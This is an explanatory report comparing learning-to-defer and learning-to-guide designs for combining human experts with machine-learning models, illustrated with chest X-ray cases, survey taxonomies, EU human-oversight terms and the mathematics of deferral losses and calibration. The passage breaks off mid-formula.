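# Learning to Defer and Learning to Guide: Two Ways of Combining Human Experts and Machine-Learning Models in Decisions

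## What does it mean for a human or a machine to be in command of a decision?

Hybrid decision-making combines a person and a machine-learning model on one decision task. Most research on it concerns decisions where mistakes have serious consequences, as in medicine or criminal justice. The field includes two opposite designs. In *learning to defer*, developers train a system in which the model decides most cases and passes the rest to a human expert. In *learning to guide*, they train a model to supply useful information on every case, and the expert makes every decision.

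Researchers have tried both designs on chest X-rays, which serve as the example here. A *case* is one scan and the question a doctor wants answered about it, such as whether the patient has fluid around a lung. The *expert* is the human decision-maker, here a radiologist. A *classifier* is a model that takes a scan and outputs one of a fixed set of labels, such as "effusion" or "no effusion". The *ground truth* is the correct label, and researchers score both the classifier and the radiologist against it.

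### One scan, four arrangements

Suppose a scan shows a faint haze at the base of the left lung. It may be a small pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall, or it may be nothing.

If the model decides alone, the classifier outputs "effusion" and that label goes into the patient's record. No radiologist looks at the image.

A system that defers also has a *deferral policy*, a function that assigns each case to the model or to the expert. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) describes a main model that classifies and a deferral model that chooses who decides. For the hazy scan, the policy may estimate that the classifier does badly on faint effusions and that the radiologist does better. It then sends her the scan, and she reads it as she would if the classifier did not exist. If the policy assigns the scan to the classifier, the classifier's label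 stands and she never sees the image. Learning to defer differs from an older technique, learning to reject, because it takes into account how good the expert is as well as how unsure the model is.

The model can instead make a *recommendation*, or proposed decision. The radiologist sees the scan and the model's label, "effusion", and either accepts the label or replaces it with her own. In their 2026 survey, *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues call this human oversight and describe it as the simplest and most widely used kind of hybrid system.

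Finally, the model can give *guidance*, which describes features relevant to the decision but does not state a decision. For this scan, the guidance might be "hazy opacity at the left base, heart of normal size". The radiologist reads the text, looks at the image and decides. *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models* (2023) proposed this approach and contrasted it with systems that suggest decisions.

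Whether a statement is guidance or a recommendation depends on the question being decided. Radiology reports commonly have a findings section, which describes the image, and an impression, which gives the conclusion. "Haze at the left base" is guidance for a radiologist deciding whether there is an effusion. "Pleural effusion present" is a recommendation on that question, but it is guidance for a doctor choosing a treatment. Some papers also draw the distinction more loosely. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) counts suggested labels with confidence levels as guidance, although a suggested label is a recommendation in the sense above.

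### Why not leave the scan to the model, or to the radiologist?

Full automation is the cheapest of the four arrangements, but hospitals have reasons to avoid it. Banerjee, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models*, list ethical, safety and legal concerns, and add that the law sometimes forbids it. Sun and colleagues raise a more practical problem. A model with high sensitivity but low specificity flags nearly every diseased scan, but also many healthy ones. Doctors then have to clear the false alarms, which adds to the work the tool was meant to reduce.

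Relying on the radiologist alone has drawbacks too. Scans arrive in large numbers, and delays in reading them delay care. She also makes mistakes, though they tend to differ from the model's. Punzi and colleagues give this difference as a reason to build hybrid systems. People bring context and common sense, and may have information the model lacks, such as a patient's history, while machines bring computing power and scale.

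Sun and colleagues give figures for this from Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists read with and without AI assistance. On the 14 conditions for which the AI tool gave an output, the tool alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with the tool's help 92.3%. Although these averages are close, the tool was more accurate than the unaided radiologists on some conditions and less accurate on others, and its help improved their readings on only some conditions. The tool alone and the assisted radiologists both outperformed the unaided radiologists most on pleural effusion, enlarged heart and fracture. Because different radiologists read different scans, Sun and colleagues pooled them into a single composite reader, so the 91.9% is not the accuracy of any individual radiologist.

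A team that performs better than the expert alone and better than the model alone has *complementarity*. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats it as a yes-or-no property of a way of working together, on a particular task and dataset. The condition, which *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also states, is

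$$L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{human}}, L_{\text{model}})$$

where each $L$ is the loss, or measured error, on that dataset. The assisted radiologists in Collab-CXR pass: their error rate is 7.7%, against 8.0% for the tool and 8.1% for the unaided readers. They pass by 0.3 percentage points, and Sun and colleagues report no significance test for that gap. Since the definition sets no minimum margin, a "yes" can mean very little in practice.

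*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) also uses "complementarity" for a situation in which neither the human nor the algorithm does better on every case. A team could then do better than either alone, but a person or a policy still has to know which of the two to trust on each case. Banerjee and colleagues broaden the term in another way, to include a team that decides equally well with less mental effort. They use a separate word, *synergy*, for teams that improve individual decisions and not just the average. Involving a human doesn't guarantee any of these benefits. TechDispatch (2025), a European report on human oversight of automated decisions, lists the belief that combined systems work better among its "wrong assumptions".

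### The two structures in symbols

Write $x$ for a case, $f(x)$ for the classifier's label and $h(x)$ for the label the expert would give unaided. (Punzi and colleagues write $h(x, z)$, where $z$ stands for the expertise that the human brings; the shorter form leaves $z$ implicit.) The deferral policy $r(x)$ takes the value 0 or 1, and the system's decision is

$$\text{decision}(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } r(x) = 0 \\ h(x) & \text{if } r(x) = 1 \end{cases}$$

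According to Banerjee and colleagues, most existing work on hybrid decision-making has exactly one agent decide each case. They call this principle *separation of responsibilities*.

Learning to guide has no such branch. With $g(x)$ for the guidance on case $x$, the decision is

$$\text{decision}(x) = h(x, g(x)) \quad \text{for every } x$$

The formula no longer includes the classifier. A follow-up, *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026), keeps the same structure but changes how the system produces the text.

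| Arrangement | Final label | Scans the radiologist reads | What she has in front of her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | $f(x)$ | None | Nothing |
| Deferral | $f(x)$ or $h(x)$, depending on $r(x)$ | Those with $r(x) = 1$ | The scan |
| Recommendation | $f(x)$ if she accepts it, otherwise her own label | All | The scan and $f(x)$ |
| Guidance | $h(x, g(x))$ | All | The scan and $g(x)$ |

The formulas determine who reads which scans. If a policy defers 30 scans out of 100, the radiologist reads only those 30, and this reduction in work is the main attraction of deferral. Banerjee and colleagues object that the deferred scans are typically the hardest and that she gets no help with them. No human in the system looks at the other 70, so nobody can notice when the classifier gets one wrong. Under guidance, she reads all 100. Banerjee and colleagues concede that this demands more of her, but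 they consider the extra work necessary to keep a person in control.

The two structures also differ in what they can achieve. A deferral system can only output a label that the classifier or the human would have given alone. Suppose a classifier and a radiologist each mislabel 8 of 100 scans, including 3 that both mislabel. A perfect deferral policy would choose the correct label whenever either of them gives it, but would still make 3 errors. The worst possible policy would make 13.

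Guidance has neither limit. A sentence about the left lung base may lead the radiologist to the right answer on a scan that she and the classifier would both have missed. It may also lead her to the wrong answer on a scan that she would have read correctly without it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* notes that, in a task with several classes, interacting teams in general may settle on a class that neither member proposed at first. So guidance can in principle do better than the best deferral policy or worse than the worst, depending on how people respond to what they read.

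### Automation bias

One well-known hazard in that response is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Banerjee and colleagues connect it to anchoring, in which people hold on to a first impression and stop looking for alternatives. They argue that anchoring is stronger when the first impression comes from an algorithm, because people over-trust the machine and disregard their own opinion.

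Proponents of learning to guide criticize deferral systems for encouraging automation bias, and say that learning to guide prevents it because the expert makes every decision. Neither claim is quite right as stated. Under strict deferral, the radiologist has no machine label to accept too readily, because she gets none with the scans she reads and never reads the scans the classifier keeps. The criticism applies much better to systems that recommend a decision to the expert, and to deferral systems in which someone reviews the classifier's decisions afterwards.

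Guidance is still machine output, and a radiologist who reads "haze at the left base" may study that part of the image and neglect the rest. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the models they use to write guidance can produce untrue statements. The text of the European Union's AI Act on the European Commission's *Article 14* page associates automation bias with systems that provide "information or recommendations", which covers guidance as well as proposed decisions. Leaving out the proposed decision may well reduce automation bias, but that is a claim about human behaviour, which the formula $h(x, g(x))$ cannot establish.

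### Two senses of "human-in-command"

In research on hybrid decision-making, command refers to who decides each case. Mazzoni, Pellungrini and Guidotti (2024), in *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, use the word this way to describe BRIDGET, a proposed system that alternates between two phases. In the human-in-command phase, the person makes all the decisions, and the machine offers a suggestion when it disagrees and has a good enough track record. In the machine-in-command phase, the machine makes most of the decisions and calls on the person when its confidence is low. In this sense, learning to defer is machine-in-command, while recommendation and guidance are human-in-command.

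European policy documents use the phrase for something broader. In April 2019 a High-Level Expert Group that the European Commission had set up presented the guidelines found on the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page. They name three approaches to human oversight, and the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper of the same day, defines them:

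- *Human-in-the-loop* means human intervention in every decision cycle of the system, which the Commission calls "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases.
- *Human-on-the-loop* means that people can intervene while the system is being designed and can monitor it in operation.
- *Human-in-command* means that people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it. They may choose not to use it in a given situation, set how much discretion its users have, or make sure that someone can override its decisions.

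Researchers and the Commission can classify the same arrangement differently. If a deferral system settles 70% of a hospital's chest scans with no radiologist involved, researchers would call that machine-in-command. But the hospital has a human in command as the Commission defines it if the head of radiology chooses which clinics use the system, reserves children's scans for her staff and can switch the system off. Conversely, a radiologist who decides every case with guidance from a tool her managers require her to use is in command in the researchers' sense. In the Commission's terms she is a human in the loop, and command over the system's use lies with her managers, if anyone exercises it.

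In BRIDGET, the machine takes over only if the person designates it as the main decision-maker, and the person can take the decisions back when the machine's reliability drops. During the machine-in-command phase, the machine is therefore in command of most individual decisions, while the person remains in command of the system's use.

Neither sense guarantees that the person has real power in the job. TechDispatch lists the idea that human operators have the authority to decide as a wrong assumption. A radiologist who must justify every departure from the software to a superior may have little authority, even if a diagram of the system shows the radiologist making the decision. From here on, this report uses *human-in-command* in the researchers' sense, meaning that the expert makes every decision and the model only assists.

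## How do the surveys arrange the field?

The fullest survey of hybrid decision-making is by Punzi and colleagues, which *ACM Computing Surveys* accepted in January 2026. It divides the field into three parts, as did an earlier version, *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024). The survey covers learning to defer at length but does not mention learning to guide. Only the papers that propose learning to guide place both designs in one scheme, and they divide the field quite differently.

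### Three paradigms

Punzi and colleagues sort hybrid systems into human oversight, learning to abstain, and learning together. Their running example is a dermatologist looking for melanoma.

Human oversight is the arrangement in which the model makes a recommendation. The survey defines it as a function of the case $x$, the model's prediction $f(x)$ and the human's own expertise $z$:

$$\rho(x, f(x), z) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if she accepts } f(x) \\ 1 & \text{if she rejects } f(x) \text{ and decides herself} \end{cases}$$

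Punzi and colleagues put explanation methods here too, since a radiologist who knows which features led to a label can check it better. They also list ways oversight fails. Some overseers reject more of the model's output with every error they notice, while others approve almost anything. These failures are part of their case for the next paradigm.

Learning to abstain, in which an algorithm assigns each case to the model or to a person, includes both learning to reject and learning to defer. The two differ in the penalty for passing a case to the person. Suppose a wrong label carries a penalty of 1, and a rejecting system incurs a fixed penalty of 0.1 for each scan it passes to a radiologist. It will pass along every scan where the classifier's chance of error is above 10%, including a blurred scan that the radiologist would misread more often than the classifier. A deferring system accounts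 for the radiologist's likely error and keeps the blurred scan. Rejection is therefore the special case of deferral in which the penalty for using the human is the same for every case. Punzi and colleagues credit this result to a 2018 paper by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel. They add that nobody has thoroughly investigated whether learning to reject helps a human partner, who may find the rejected cases just as hard.

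In learning together, the person and the model exchange reasons as well as answers. In explanatory interactive learning, for example, the model explains some of its predictions, the person corrects the explanations, and the model retrains on the corrections. If an explanation shows that the classifier relied on a hospital's marker in the corner of the scan, the radiologist can mark that region as irrelevant. The survey compares such systems by the language the two sides use (formal logic, ordinary language or explanations), whether corrections arrive during training or during use, and how much work it takes to incorporate them.

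Punzi and colleagues order the paradigms by increasing integration and control over the learning process, but a later paradigm does not always give the human more control over individual decisions. Under oversight, the radiologist can overrule any label she reviews, but under deferral she has no say over the scans the classifier keeps. The 2024 version can therefore mislead when it describes each paradigm as extending the control a human can exert over the AI system. Punzi and colleagues come close to conceding this in 2026, when they describe deferral as "exclusively a machine-side operation".

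### How the survey's authors chose papers

For learning to abstain, Punzi and colleagues searched Google Scholar and DBLP, a computer-science bibliography, for seven phrases, including "learning to defer", "selective classification" and "deferral policy". They favoured highly cited papers and leading venues. From 150 papers they selected 37 on learning to reject and 63 on learning to defer. The 2024 version reports 37 and 53, also from 150, so they either selected ten more papers from the same pool later or did not update the total.

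They treated the other two paradigms less systematically. For human oversight, they picked studies that show why abstention might be needed. For learning together, they started from phrases such as "active learning" and "human in the loop", then followed citations until they found nothing else relevant. They call the result a discussion of representative work because the approaches vary so much. The paper counts reflect these choices, so they don't measure how much research or practice each paradigm accounts for.

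The survey concentrates on discriminative models, which assign labels or scores to cases, and leaves out most work on generative models, including large language models. Punzi and colleagues consider generative systems too unpredictable and too hard to explain for high-stakes decisions. They add that language models can amplify social biases and are vulnerable to maliciously designed inputs. Uncertainty is also easier to estimate with discriminative models, and abstention depends on those estimates. Punzi and colleagues expect generative AI to need its own survey.

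They include a short section that fits language models into the three paradigms. Under human oversight, they cite a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. Under learning to abstain, they cite methods that let a language model decline to answer, and *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of the topic by Wen and colleagues. They are less consistent about learning together. They exclude the usual ways of fitting a language model to its users. For example, they exclude training on human preferences because it passes information in only one direction, and corrections made in a prompt because they have no lasting effect on the model. Yet in their example of AI-assisted programming, learning together occurs when a developer's corrections and constraints shape the model's later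 output.

The case for leaving language models out is reasonable when the model would make the decision. It is weaker when the model only describes a scan to a radiologist, though Punzi and colleagues point out that fluently worded mistakes can mislead her too.

### Machines in control, humans in control

The survey further divides learning together by whether machines or humans are in control, citing *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan and colleagues, 2025). When machines are in control, people contribute mainly to improve the model's performance. In active learning, for example, the model selects cases it is unsure about and a person labels them. When humans are in control, the person is the primary decision-maker and remains fully accountable, while the machine supplies "suggestions or intermediate results".

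Machine-in-command and human-in-command both fall under learning together, so they don't correspond to these headings. Deferral falls under learning to abstain and is not among the examples of machines in control. A radiologist who labels scans for active learning is helping to train a model, and patients' diagnoses need not depend on her answers.

The label "machines in control" also does not fit every method grouped under it. Punzi and colleagues include machine teaching, in which experts deliberately instruct a model, even though they say that the experts largely control that process. The methods under the label are all meant to improve the model.

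### Where would learning to guide go?

The term "learning to guide" does not appear in the main text of the 2026 survey by Punzi and colleagues, and the reference list includes none of the papers that propose it. The survey cites a similarly titled paper, *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, for a method in which people study a model's explanations and then create extra training data.

The survey's focus on abstention, its preference for highly cited work and its exclusion of most generative models are more likely reasons for omitting *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models* than dates or search phrases. The paper appeared in 2023, before the survey's January 2026 revision, and has "learning to defer" among its keywords.

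Learning to guide doesn't fit neatly into any of the three paradigms. The survey's formal definition of human oversight requires a prediction that the person can accept or reject. A radiologist who rejects the statement "haze at the left base" still has not decided whether there is an effusion. The section on language models, however, describes oversight more loosely, as people reviewing AI outputs and making the final decision, and guidance would fit that description.

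Learning together looks more promising, because guidance could count as one of the "intermediate results" that a machine supplies when humans are in control. The formal definition is again an obstacle. In its simplest form it is

$$\hat{y} = f_\theta(x, z)$$

where $z$ is information from the human and $\theta$ stands for model parameters that change through interaction. Here the model produces the output and the human contributes an input. Guidance reverses the roles, since the decision is $h(x, g(x))$. The survey also requires communication in both directions. In the 2023 proposal, the expert scores pieces of guidance and the developers use her scores to retrain the model, but she never explains her reasoning to it. Punzi and colleagues exclude training on human preferences from learning together partly because it does not reveal each side's reasoning, and they would probably have to exclude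 learning to guide on the same ground.

Even so, they note in their conclusion that people who oversee a model, or receive cases from one, rarely learn why it is uncertain or what to do about the uncertainty. Learning to guide is supposed to fill much the same gap, and Banerjee and colleagues make a similar complaint about deferral.

### Other dividing lines

Banerjee and colleagues divide the field by whether a system separates responsibilities, that is, assigns each case to one agent. They contrast learning to guide, which doesn't, with learning to defer and its relatives, such as algorithmic triage, learning under human assistance and learning to complement. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026) repeats this division. For separation of responsibilities, it cites the same nine works that Banerjee and colleagues cited two years earlier, none of them later than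 2022.

Banerjee and colleagues say that most current approaches separate responsibilities, while Punzi and colleagues call human oversight the most widely used approach. Both may be right if the former mean research algorithms and the latter mean systems in use. But the disagreement reveals that the two-way division has no separate place for a model that recommends a decision on every case. The approaches classed as separating responsibilities also vary more than that principle suggests. One of the nine works is a deferral system by Keswani and colleagues. According to Punzi and colleagues, systems of this kind can select a committee that includes the classifier and combine the members' answers, so more than one agent contributes to a single decision.

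Mazzoni and colleagues classify hybrid systems by the primary decision-maker and by whether training is continuous or stationary. Stationary training uses a fixed dataset and then stops. They classify learning to defer as machine-led and stationary. Their human-led example is skeptical learning, in which the system prompts a person to reconsider her decision when there is reason to doubt it, and the model keeps learning from her final answers.

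The two classifications coincide in these two examples, but not in every system. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tune their guidance model before evaluating it, so their version of learning to guide is human-led and stationary. The 2023 proposal is closer to continuous because it repeats rounds of scoring and retraining. Deferral need not be stationary either, since Keswani and colleagues also developed a version that retrains on a stream of incoming cases.

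*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, which predates learning to guide, distinguishes an AI that only advises from a system that assigns cases. Its example is fraud detection. Thousands of purchases arrive each day and analysts can review perhaps 5% of them, so a model that only advises would leave far too many for people to decide. The paper mostly calls for better assignment, despite the phrase "beyond learning to defer" in its subtitle. It calls for systems that work within analysts' limited time, learn from cases no human reviewed and keep up as fraudsters change tactics.

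The same paper gives a reason why advice and deferral are hard to combine. Developers often train the classifier and the deferral policy together, which lets the classifier specialize in the cases it will keep. It then becomes useless on the cases that go to the analysts, who might have wanted its score as evidence. The paper suggests training the classifier before the assignment policy. A model trained that way could combine the two roles, keeping some cases and advising the analysts on the rest.

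The table shows where each scheme puts the two designs, along with recommendations. "Not placed" means that the scheme does not explicitly assign the design to a category, and any category that follows is an inference from the scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Basis of the division | Learning to defer | Learning to guide | Recommendations on every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punzi and colleagues, paradigms | Depth of integration | Learning to abstain | Not placed; partly fits human oversight and learning together | Human oversight |
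| Punzi and colleagues, control | Whether the aim is a better model or a better human decision | Not placed | Not placed; closest to humans in control | Human oversight, outside this division |
| Mazzoni and colleagues, decision-maker | Who makes most decisions | Machine-led | Not placed; human-led | Not placed; human-led |
| Mazzoni and colleagues, training | Whether the model keeps learning | Stationary | Not placed; depends on the version | Not placed; depends on the system |
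| Banerjee and colleagues | Whether one agent handles each case | Separation of responsibilities | Learning to guide | No separate category |
| *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* | Whether the AI advises or the system assigns cases | Assignment | Not placed; closest to advice | Advice |

Pairing learning to defer with machine-in-command, and learning to guide with human-in-command, combines categories from several papers. Banerjee and colleagues contrast deferring with guiding. The command labels come from Mazzoni and colleagues, who cite learning to guide only in passing, as other work focused on explanation.

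The first half of the pairing is only a rule of thumb, because the machine in a deferral system need not make most of the decisions. If the radiologist is more accurate than the classifier on 80 scans out of 100 and her time costs nothing, a good policy will send her all 80.

Human oversight with recommendations is neither learning to defer nor learning to guide. The radiologist makes the final decision, as in learning to guide, but she starts from a proposed decision, which learning to guide withholds. In a busy clinic, she may not make every final decision. Punzi and colleagues point out that people are usually the bottleneck and cannot monitor every prediction. If she checks one scan in ten, the classifier's labels stand for the other nine, and no trained policy has chosen which scans she checks.

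## How does a learning-to-defer system choose which cases to hand over?

A clinic with time to check only one scan in ten could pick the scans on which the classifier is least sure. This approach is called learning to reject, and it is decades older than learning to defer. C. K. Chow published a version for character recognition in 1957 and studied the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. Learning to defer uses most of the same mathematics but changes one term.

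### Rejection at a fixed cost

As before, a wrong label carries a penalty of 1 and passing a case on carries a fixed penalty, now written $c$. Write $P(y=k \mid x)$ for the probability that label $k$ is the correct one for scan $x$. If the classifier outputs the most probable label, its expected penalty is one minus that label's probability. The system should therefore reject the scan whenever

$$\max_k P(y=k \mid x) < 1-c$$

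Developers can add this rule to almost any trained classifier by treating its highest score as its confidence and setting a threshold. In 2016, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri instead trained two functions, a classifier and a separate rejector, so rejection no longer had to depend on a confidence threshold. The penalty was still a constant.

A constant penalty makes sense if rejected scans go to someone who is equally reliable on all of them. Few radiologists are.

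### Putting the expert's errors into the loss

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the constant with the expert's own loss on each case. In the notation used above, with $\ell$ for the loss on a single case, the two totals over a training set are

$$\text{reject:}\quad \sum_i \big[(1-r_i)\,\ell(y_i, f(x_i)) + r_i\, c\,\big]$$

$$\text{defer:}\quad \sum_i \big[(1-r_i)\,\ell(y_i, f(x_i)) + r_i\,\big(\ell(y_i, h(x_i)) + c\big)\big]$$

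If the expert's loss is the same number $\alpha$ on every case, the deferral total becomes the rejection total with a penalty of $\alpha + c$. Rejection is therefore a special case of deferral.

Madras and colleagues tested the change on real records of criminal defendants, using simulated decision-makers. The task was to predict who would reoffend. For one test they built a decision-maker with information that no judge could have in advance, namely whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently. They then flipped her answers 30% of the time for defendants below the average age. Overall she was less accurate than the classifier. At every rate of deferral, systems that learned to defer were more accurate than systems that learned to reject, and they sent her more of the older defendants, on whom she was reliable. The best of them outperformed both her and a classifier working alone.

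Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, extended the method to any number of labels. If each error counts as 1 and consulting the expert on case $x$ costs $c(x)$, the *system loss* is

$$L(f,r) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0] \;+\; \big(\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]+c(x)\big)\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases. The first part counts the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps. The second part counts the expert's errors on the cases she receives, plus the cost of asking her.

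The best policy follows in a few lines. The loss is an average over cases and nothing links one case to another, so the system can minimise it one case at a time. Let $q_{\text{model}}(x)$ be the probability of the most probable label, which is the best any classifier can do on $x$. Let $q_{\text{expert}}(x)$ be the probability that the expert is right on a case that looks like $x$. Keeping the case has an expected loss of $1 - q_{\text{model}}(x)$, and deferring it has an expected loss of $1 - q_{\text{expert}}(x) + c(x)$. Deferring is better when

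$$q_{\text{expert}}(x) - c(x) > q_{\text{model}}(x)$$

Both probabilities depend only on the system's input. A radiologist may know that a patient had surgery last week, but the policy has only the image, so it has to identify the kinds of image on which her extra knowledge tends to help.

### A worked example with 1,000 scans

In this invented example, a hospital has 1,000 chest scans: 700 are clear, 200 are ambiguous, and 100 are context-dependent, meaning the right reading depends on the patient's history. The classifier and the radiologist have different accuracies on each group.

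| Group | Scans | Model right | Expert right | Who decides under deferral | Right under deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 679 (97%) | 658 (94%) | Model | 679 |
| Ambiguous | 200 | 150 (75%) | 160 (80%) | Expert | 160 |
| Context-dependent | 100 | 55 (55%) | 85 (85%) | Expert | 85 |
| Total | 1,000 | 884 | 903 | | 924 |

If there is no penalty for using the radiologist's time, the policy sends her the ambiguous and context-dependent scans. The system gets 924 of the 1,000 scans right, 21 more than she would alone, and she reads 300 of them instead of all 1,000.

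Now suppose the hospital would accept 6 extra mistakes to save 100 readings, so each reading counts as 0.06 errors. On ambiguous scans, this lowers her 80% to 74%, just below the model's 75%, so the model keeps that group. On context-dependent scans, she still leads by 79% to 55%. The system now gets 914 right with 100 readings. That is ten fewer correct decisions than before, but the hospital prefers the result because 914 minus 6 for the readings is 908, while the earlier 924 minus 18 for 300 readings is 906.

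Rejection goes wrong when the expert is less accurate than the model on the cases handed over. Suppose readings are free again, but the radiologist is right on only 70% of ambiguous scans. A deferral policy leaves those scans with the model and gets 914 decisions right overall. A rejector with a 90% confidence threshold hands them to the radiologist because the model's confidence is only 75%, and it gets 904 right, ten fewer.

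A lower threshold would fix this case. At 70% confidence, the rejector would keep the ambiguous scans and hand over only the context-dependent ones. But no threshold fixes the problem when the expert is weakest where the model is also weakest. Suppose she is right on 80% of ambiguous scans and only 50% of context-dependent ones. The best result, 894 correct, comes from handing her only the ambiguous scans. The rejector cannot do this because the model is less sure about the context-dependent scans, so any threshold that hands over the ambiguous scans hands those over too. It can get at most 889 right.

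The system loss also does not account for which groups the errors affect. Mozannar and Sontag ran a test on 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. They measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert. When they combined the two by sending each tweet to whichever was more confident, the gap rose to 0.449, and their own method did not do significantly better. Madras and colleagues had already addressed this problem by adding a penalty to the loss for unequal error rates between groups. With that penalty, their systems could defer at different rates for each group to offset a biased decision-maker.

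### Training with a "defer" class

The optimal rule depends on two unknown probabilities, so developers train a system to approximate it. Ideally they would minimise the system loss directly, but that loss is a count of errors. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments to their parameters, each in the direction that lowers the loss. A small adjustment usually changes no labels, so the count stays the same and doesn't show which direction would lower it. When a label does change, the count jumps. Punzi and colleagues note that this makes the minimisation intractable for many kinds of model. Developers usually replace the count with a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that is easy to minimise and whose minimum leads to nearly the same decisions.

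Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by treating deferral as one more label. For pleural effusion, their network would have three outputs: "effusion", "no effusion" and "defer". The network gives each output a score, and a standard function called the softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Write $p_k(x)$ for the share of label $k$ and $p_\perp(x)$ for the share of "defer". On a training scan with correct label $y$ and expert label $h$, the loss is

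$$L_{CE} = -\log p_y(x) \;-\; \mathbb{1}[h = y]\,\log p_\perp(x)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss used to train ordinary classifiers. It is small when the correct label has a large share. The second term appears only if the expert was right on this scan, and it is small when "defer" has a large share. When the expert was wrong, training is the same as for an ordinary classifier. When she was right, training has to balance the two terms, because the shares add up to 1 and raising one means lowering another.

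Over many similar scans the competition settles in the right place. The average loss on scans that look like $x$ is

$$-\sum_k P(y=k\mid x)\,\log p_k(x) \;-\; q_{\text{expert}}(x)\,\log p_\perp(x)$$

and a sum of this form is smallest when each share is proportional to its weight. The weights of the labels add up to 1 and the weight of "defer" is $q_{\text{expert}}(x)$, so every share is its weight divided by $1 + q_{\text{expert}}(x)$. "Defer" has the largest share exactly when the expert is likelier to be right than the model. The table gives the ideal shares for the invented scans, on the assumption that all scans in a group look equally uncertain to the model.

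| Group | Likelier label | Other label | "Defer" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.500 | 0.015 | 0.485 | Model |
| Ambiguous | 0.417 | 0.139 | 0.444 | Expert |
| Context-dependent | 0.297 | 0.243 | 0.459 | Expert |

The margins are narrow for the clear and ambiguous groups, so a real network trained on limited data could easily make the wrong deferral decision for them.

Mozannar and Sontag also added an adjustable weight, $\alpha$, which multiplies the first term on scans the expert gets right. With $\alpha$ below 1, training focuses less on classifying those scans and more on classifying the rest.

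### What consistency guarantees

Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate is *consistent*. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) defines this to mean that minimising the surrogate over all possible functions is equivalent to minimising the original loss. With unlimited data and a model that could represent any function, minimising a consistent surrogate would therefore lead to the right policy.

Consistency can mean little for real models, which are limited in what they can fit. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a classifier that can draw only straight boundaries. The expert is perfect on the larger group. A classifier that tries to fit both groups fits neither, although it could have fitted the smaller group well and left the larger one to the expert. They therefore define a further property, *realizable consistency*. A surrogate has this property if minimising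 it within the developers' chosen types of model leads to an error rate close to zero whenever some classifier and policy of those types would make no errors.

In a simulation of a similar situation, their method was on average 6.39 percentage points more accurate over 200 trials than a system that trained the classifier without regard to the expert. But it achieved this with $\alpha = 0$, a setting that makes the network ignore the correct label wherever the expert is right. With $\alpha = 1$ it only matched the simpler system. The surrogate is consistent only at $\alpha = 1$, so the gain came from a version without the consistency guarantee.

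A system can also learn never to defer. Mozannar and Sontag extended the loss used by Madras and colleagues to several labels, and proved that the extended loss is realizable-consistent for neural networks but not consistent. In their test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained with this loss never deferred. During training, the classifier's loss fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so keeping each case always seemed to give the lower loss.

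Later work sought losses with both properties. *Who Should Predict?* proposes a realizable-consistent surrogate but leaves open whether it is also consistent in the ordinary sense. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) addresses that question and develops losses with both guarantees. Neither guarantee covers the usual situation, in which the model is limited and every available policy makes some errors.

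### Can the scores be read as probabilities?

A system can defer the right cases and still give wrong estimates of how likely the expert is to be right. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, examined whether Mozannar and Sontag's system is *calibrated*. When a calibrated system estimates a 70% chance that the expert is right, she is right on about 70 of every 100 such cases.

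The share of "defer" is not itself that chance. For ambiguous scans it is 0.444, while the expert is right 80% of the time. Rearranging the formula for the ideal shares recovers the correct figure:

$$q_{\text{expert}}(x) = \frac{p_\perp(x)}{1-p_\perp(x)} = \frac{0.444}{0.556} \approx 0.80$$

However, the softmax can produce a $p_\perp$ above one half. If $p_\perp$ is 0.6, the formula gives the expert a 150% chance of being right. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert, Verma and Nalisnick got impossible values for 39.4% of the test images.

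They replaced the softmax with separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each label and one for "defer". With $s_k(x)$ for the score of label $k$, $s_\perp(x)$ for the score of "defer", and $\phi(s) = \log(1+e^{-s})$, which is small when $s$ is large and positive, the *one-vs-all* loss is

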